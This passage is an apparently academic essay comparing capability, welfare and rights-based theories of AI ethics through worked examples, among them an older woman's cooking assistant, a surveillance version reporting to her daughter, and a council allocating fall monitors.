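The other entitlement is to pursue her own idea of a good life, as long as she doesn't damage other people's basic entitlements. Let $v(b)$ be a list of scores for how well a way of living $b$ serves each of her considered goals. Her best available lives, $M$, are those that no other available life beats. One life beats another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one.

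These entitlements lead to two necessary conditions for a morally permissible interaction. Writing $Q'$ and $Q^{*\prime}$ for her freedom and real freedom afterwards, the first condition is that the interaction must leave her at least one life that meets every minimum:

$$Q^{*\prime} \neq \varnothing$$

The second is that for each of her best lives before the interaction, she must have one afterwards that is at least as good on every goal:

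$$\text{for every } b \in M \text{ there is a } b' \in Q' \text{ with } v(b') \ge v(b)$$

The food lottery breaks the first condition even if the draw is honest, because a dead person does not have a life that meets any minimum. The FAT criteria lacked a substantive rule of this kind.

It is easier for a system to avoid doing wrong than to do good. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, London says it is "difficult to do things that are really beneficial". A smart speaker that lets Ruth play music without finding her phone adds something to $Q$, but London and Heidari call this only a weak benefit because it makes little difference to most people's lives. A system can provide a meaningful benefit in either of two ways. It can improve someone's real freedom, especially by raising them above a minimum they couldn't otherwise reach, as when software helps rescuers find people in collapsed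 buildings. Or it can give them a better way to pursue their own goals, as when it helps a small shop owner build a website she couldn't afford to commission.

### Ruth's assistant

Suppose Ruth already lives above every minimum, and cares most about company and privacy. She loves having friends to dinner, but she now buys the same jar three times and loses track of recipes. An assistant that plans meals, keeps a shopping list and talks her through the cooking could help. The scores below are invented, and London and Heidari would not want anyone to reduce a real life to two numbers.

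| | Company | Privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: simple meals alone | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Before: dinners with her daughter's help | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| With the assistant: dinners on her own | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| With an assistant that reports to her daughter: dinners on her own | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Before Ruth gets an assistant, neither of her options is better than the other, and which she prefers is up to her. The helpful assistant gives her a life that is better than both, which is a meaningful benefit.

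Now suppose that Ruth's daughter, Clare, buys a version that records what happens in the flat and sends Clare reports, and that Ruth can't switch it off. None of the lives now open to Ruth scores more than 4 for privacy, so none matches either of her old options on both goals. Clare has broken the second condition, even though Ruth's total has gone up from 12 to 13.

Suppose instead that Ruth can switch the whole device off, but it sends reports whenever it is on. She keeps her old options, and Clare breaks neither condition. But 9 and 4 doesn't beat 3 and 9, or 6 and 6, so by London and Heidari's definition the reporting version still isn't a meaningful benefit. That seems too strict, because Ruth might reasonably choose it and be glad of it.

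### How help turns into something else

London and Heidari complain that people often describe every wrong an AI system does as unfairness or bias. In their model, they distinguish several wrongs that have little to do with how the system treats one group compared with another.

| Wrong | What the other party does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Limits Ruth's options for what they think is her own good | Clare values Ruth's safety above her privacy, and Ruth doesn't |
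| Coercion | Threatens to make her worse off | Clare will stop helping with money unless Ruth accepts the device |
| Deception | Controls what she knows | Clare hides how much the device records |
| Exploitation | Steers her for somebody else's material gain | The maker designs the menus so that she buys things she doesn't want |
| Domination | Has the power to steer her for any purpose, whatever her own goals | The maker chooses what news she hears in order to win her vote |

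They treat the others as forms of domination. In each, Ruth ends up living by someone else's goals, whereas someone who assists her adopts her goals because they are hers.

Paternalism is sometimes justified. London and Heidari describe two friends talking on a subway platform. One is so absorbed that she steps onto the wrong train, and the other drags her off. This is acceptable because the second friend knows where the first wants to go, the first has missed a fact that would change her mind, there is no time to tell her, and a tug on the arm is a minor intrusion. Clare can't use this defence, since she has plenty of time to talk to her mother about falls. But Ruth could ask for software that stops her buying gift cards after a suspicious phone call, because she would be protecting her own considered goals from a moment of panic.

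The model deals less well with exploitation that involves no threat or trick. Suppose the maker offers Ruth the assistant cheaply and earns a fortune from her recordings. She understands the deal, accepts it and gains from it, so her options have improved. London and Heidari still want to call this wrong. They argue that a person reaches the minimum for affiliation only if others treat her as a moral equal, which includes offering her fair terms, so an unfair bargain breaks the first condition. But people disagree about which terms are fair. Some would divide the gains as an ideal market would, while others would give the larger share to whoever is worse off. The model gives no way to choose between these views. So although fairness depends on a theory of value, in this case the theory of value also depends on a prior view of fairness.

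### Putting a whole life on one scale

Someone who adds up Ruth's scores, as in the last column, is using a simple welfare view. A common version measures welfare by people's preferences and tries to satisfy them as fully as possible. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, suspects this is close to a default position among leading figures in AI, and finds it in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019).

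Tasioulas thinks the objections to this view are fatal. If enough Romans enjoy watching lions eat Christians, their combined preferences could outweigh the Christians' preference to stay alive. Preferences can also come from prejudice or false information, and people who live under oppression may learn to want less. If Ruth has been lonely for years, she may rate a life with no visitors at 7 out of 10.

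Philosophers have revised the theory to meet these objections, for instance by counting only the preferences people would have if they were well informed. That would deal with Ruth's low expectations, but it wouldn't stop a large enough crowd from outweighing a few victims.

The objection to using one scale is different, and it applies even when only one person's life is at stake. With any fixed weights, a big enough gain in company would make up for any loss of privacy, but Ruth may think that some losses can't be made up for. A defender of totals could reply that Clare's device came out ahead only because the table gave privacy too little weight. If privacy counts three times as much, the device scores 21 and simple meals alone score 30, but a larger gain in company would still reverse the result. Kantians go further than Ruth and hold that it is disrespectful to weigh certain interests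 against others at all. London and Heidari therefore keep the scores separate, which also suits people like Ruth who can't say how many dinners an hour of privacy is worth.

Keeping the scores separate also has a drawback, because often no option beats all the others. Under the model, the choice then falls to the person whose life it is. That works well for Ruth, but it doesn't help a court that has to choose one risk threshold for thousands of defendants, or a hospital with one liver and two patients. A welfare theorist can at least reach an answer in such cases, though somebody has to supply the weights.

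Tasioulas would reply that there may be no single best answer. A woman choosing a career may be right that teaching would suit her better than surgery, even if no one job is best for her. He thinks bail decisions are similar. Judges should consider how serious the charge is and who depends on the defendant, as well as the risk of flight or reoffending, and two sensible judges might weigh these differently. What looks like random error in their decisions may therefore be acceptable variation.

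### Acts that no benefit can justify

A rights-based view rules out some acts before any weighing of benefits. Tasioulas describes rights as strong barriers to what others may do to a person. He complains that people in AI tend to reduce ethics to fairness, and so overlook questions that don't depend on comparing how people are treated, such as whether automatic ranking of CVs is disrespectful to every applicant.

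His "humanistic" ethics isn't built on rights alone, though, because nobody has a right to some things that matter, such as mercy. He adds that it matters how we reach a good result and whether we take part in it. A government could make everyone content by putting a happiness drug in the water supply, but he thinks people live well by succeeding at worthwhile activities, which nobody can do passively.

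*Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (Mougan and Brand, 2023) starts from Kant's rule that we must always treat people as ends, never merely as means. It uses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's argument that things are good *for* somebody. If we take something from Eve because Adam would enjoy it more, the result is better for Adam and worse for Eve, and there is no third party for whom it is better overall.

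They try to apply this to fairness metrics. They classify metrics that compare errors, such as equal error rates, as utilitarian because these depend on outcomes. They think metrics that use only the system's decisions, such as equal selection rates, are closer to Kant's ethics. They count 12 of the 14 group metrics in one survey as utilitarian.

This classification is hard to accept. A utilitarian wants the most total good and has no reason to insist on equal error rates. The food lottery satisfies all the metrics that Mougan and Brand consider Kantian, yet it plainly uses people merely as means. Kant's rule concerns what we do to people, which selection rates don't measure.

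Mougan and Brand's discussion of lending is better. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup reported that a Black couple in North Carolina couldn't get a mortgage because one of them was a contract worker, even though they had high credit scores and more than enough savings for a deposit. Mougan and Brand accept that a bank may use willing customers to make money, but argue that it must also treat them as ends by considering their whole situation instead of a single category. The couple would have this complaint even if the bank had been equally careless with everyone. It is less clear how much a bank has to consider, since any lender must rely on some general facts about borrowers.

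### One council, three theories

Suppose a council has 100 fall monitors for older people who live alone. Each monitor has a camera and calls an ambulance if the resident falls. A program has correctly identified the 100 people most likely to fall, and nobody else would gain from a monitor. Sixty of these people would welcome a monitor, but the other 40 would hate to have a camera at home.

Suppose the extra safety adds 10 units to each resident's welfare, and the camera subtracts 6 from each unwilling resident's. If the council installs monitors only where people want them, the total gain is $60 \times 10 = 600$. If it installs all 100, the gain is $600 + 40 \times (10-6) = 760$. A council that maximises welfare should therefore override the 40 unwilling residents.

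Counting preferences seems to protect people who would rather not have the camera even when they know the risks. Suppose each would lose 3 units of preference satisfaction overall. But if each has two grown-up children who would gain 2 units apiece from knowing their parent was safe, the family gains 1 unit, and by this count the council should install the camera. It seems right to exclude the children's preferences about their parents' homes, but the reason would have to be something other than preferences, such as the idea that the parents are entitled to decide.

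On London and Heidari's view, compulsory cameras break the second condition for everyone whose best life includes privacy at home. The council can't claim justified paternalism, because it has time to explain the risks and let people choose. Under the model, it also matters whether the monitors would work for the other 60. Ratti and Graves suggest asking what a system's designers have assumed its users already have. If ten of the willing residents live two hours from an ambulance, a monitor will do little for them. On a welfare calculation, those ten would gain less, so the council might spend the money elsewhere. On the capability view, they still have a claim to the minimum, so the council should think about ambulance access.

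Someone who believes in a right to privacy reaches the same verdict on compulsory cameras without asking about anyone's life plan. The two views can differ if the council secretly puts cameras in the 60 homes whose residents would have welcomed them. These residents keep all their old options and are safer. London and Heidari could object that secrecy takes away some control over one's environment, which is on Nussbaum's list, but they would have to show that it pushes people below the minimum. A rights theorist doesn't have to show this and can object that the council should have asked the residents first.

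| What the council does | Total welfare | Capabilities | Rights as barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs all 100 | Best | Wrongs the 40 | Wrongs the 40 |
| Installs 60 with consent | Second best | Permissible | Permissible |
| Installs the same 60 in secret | Same as with consent, if nobody finds out | Depends on how much control people lose | Wrongs the 60 |
| Leaves them all in a storeroom | Worst | Fails anyone who needs one to reach the minimum | Crosses no barrier |

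The bottom row is awkward for a view that consists only of barriers. Kantians do recognise a duty to help people, as Mougan and Brand point out, but the duty doesn't determine how much help the council should give.

One could combine the theories. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) proposes that decision-makers first discard any option that falls below a minimum for dignity, justice, autonomy or privacy, then weigh the rest by criteria such as accuracy and trust. The council would probably discard the first and third rows and install the 60 monitors with consent. The method is sensible and makes people write down weights they might otherwise have hidden. But a council that set the minimum for privacy low enough could keep the first row and then choose it.

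All these verdicts also leave out an effect outside the scheme. If Clare visits her mother less because a camera is watching, Ruth may be safer but lonelier. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* draws on care ethics to argue that AI in elder care should support human relationships rather than replace them. A welfare total or a score for affiliation could include the lost visits, but only if somebody thought to ask about them.

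### Whose list, and how to measure it

The capability view needs a list, because more capabilities are not always better. Ratti and Graves give the example of being able to become a hitman. Nussbaum wants her ten capabilities in every country's constitution, arguing that a life worthy of human dignity requires them. Sen refuses to endorse a fixed list that theorists have drawn up without public discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) reports that one philosopher has counted at least 14 methods of choosing capabilities. Elizabeth Anderson, for example, includes only those that people need to take part as equal citizens, at least for purposes of political justice.

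Sen describes capabilities as freedoms to do and be what people "have reason to value". That phrase can mean what people have thought about and value, what they would value after proper reflection or debate, or what is valuable whether they agree or not. The first two readings bring back the need for a fair procedure, and the third allows an expert to overrule everyone else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Alison Jaggar's main criticism of Nussbaum is that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power, which matters a great deal when a technology company deals with an 81-year-old customer.

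LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, would raise the same question about any of the three theories. They argue that no benchmark could measure whether a system is ethical, partly because researchers would have to assume answers to moral disputes. For example, if someone can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing another person into its path, a utilitarian says to push and a Kantian says not to. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values, since people then have to say whose values they mean. That is good advice, but some of those values could still be mistaken.

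Capability theorists have a fairly good reply to the charge that they impose one way of life. They want people to have certain options, whether or not they use them. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. London and Heidari accept that Ruth may choose to live below one of the minimums, for example by working long hours at something she loves, as long as she could do otherwise. They base their list of minimums on the interest they think everyone has in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan of life. This is much less controversial than a full account of the good life, but it isn't neutral, because a community that values obedience to tradition may not want its members to revise their plans.

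Options are also harder to measure than achievements. We can count how often Ruth goes out, but if she stays at home, the count doesn't show whether she prefers to or can't manage the bus. Asking about one capability at a time can mislead us too. A poor single parent might truthfully say that she could hold a job and that she could look after her children, even though she can't do both at once. As Ratti and Graves note, it also isn't clear where Nussbaum's minimum levels lie.

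As a practical substitute, Ratti and Graves propose looking for the conditions people need before they can benefit. In their example, a company delivers healthy meals to patients with diabetes and uses software to select the patients. The developers may assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which homeless patients don't. They may also leave out scanned paper records because these are full of errors, which would exclude patients from poorer areas. In the proposed audit, developers document each step, a program flags passages that touch on such assumptions, ethicists or social scientists review them, and everyone then meets to discuss changes to the design. *CARE* (2026), a framework for technology that people use for sexual and reproductive health, similarly judges a tool by what its users can do and be rather than by how much they use it. Such methods can show that a system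 fails people, even if nobody can say exactly how far below the minimum they are.

### Good ends and bad officials

Even a correct theory of what is good would leave some wrongs undetected. Suppose a council has 100 of the helpful assistants and 200 residents, half Black and half white, who need them equally and would gain equally from them. The officials secretly give all 100 to white residents.

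The total gain in welfare is as large as possible. Every assistant provides a meaningful benefit, and nobody breaks either of London and Heidari's conditions, because the people who miss out keep every option they had. The officials haven't entered anyone's home or taken anyone's property. Yet they have plainly acted wrongly, and even the simplest bias audit would detect it, because the selection rates are 100% and 0%.

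London and Heidari acknowledge that their model doesn't address whose interests should come first, and that a product could help many people who were already privileged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that a capability theory of justice needs both a metric, which specifies the capabilities that matter, and a rule for distributing them. London and Heidari's model supplies a metric and a minimum, but no rule for distributing capabilities when there isn't enough for everyone.

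Accountability matters even if the officials are honest. They may misread Ruth's form and decide that she has no trouble with her memory. If nobody has to answer her letters, the mistake will stand, however good the theory behind the form. Tasioulas suggests that in some decisions people also care about accountability for its own sake. A patient with a suspected cancer mainly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But a convicted man has reason to want both an accurate sentence and reasons he understands, from a fellow citizen who can answer for the decision.

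A defender could expand the theory to include rights to equal treatment and to an explanation. It would then condemn the officials who favoured white residents. But the theory would become sufficient by including fairness, accountability and transparency in what people owe one another, just as fairness could be redefined to include a ban on killing. And if the council turned Ruth down, she would still need someone to show her how it had applied the theory to her.
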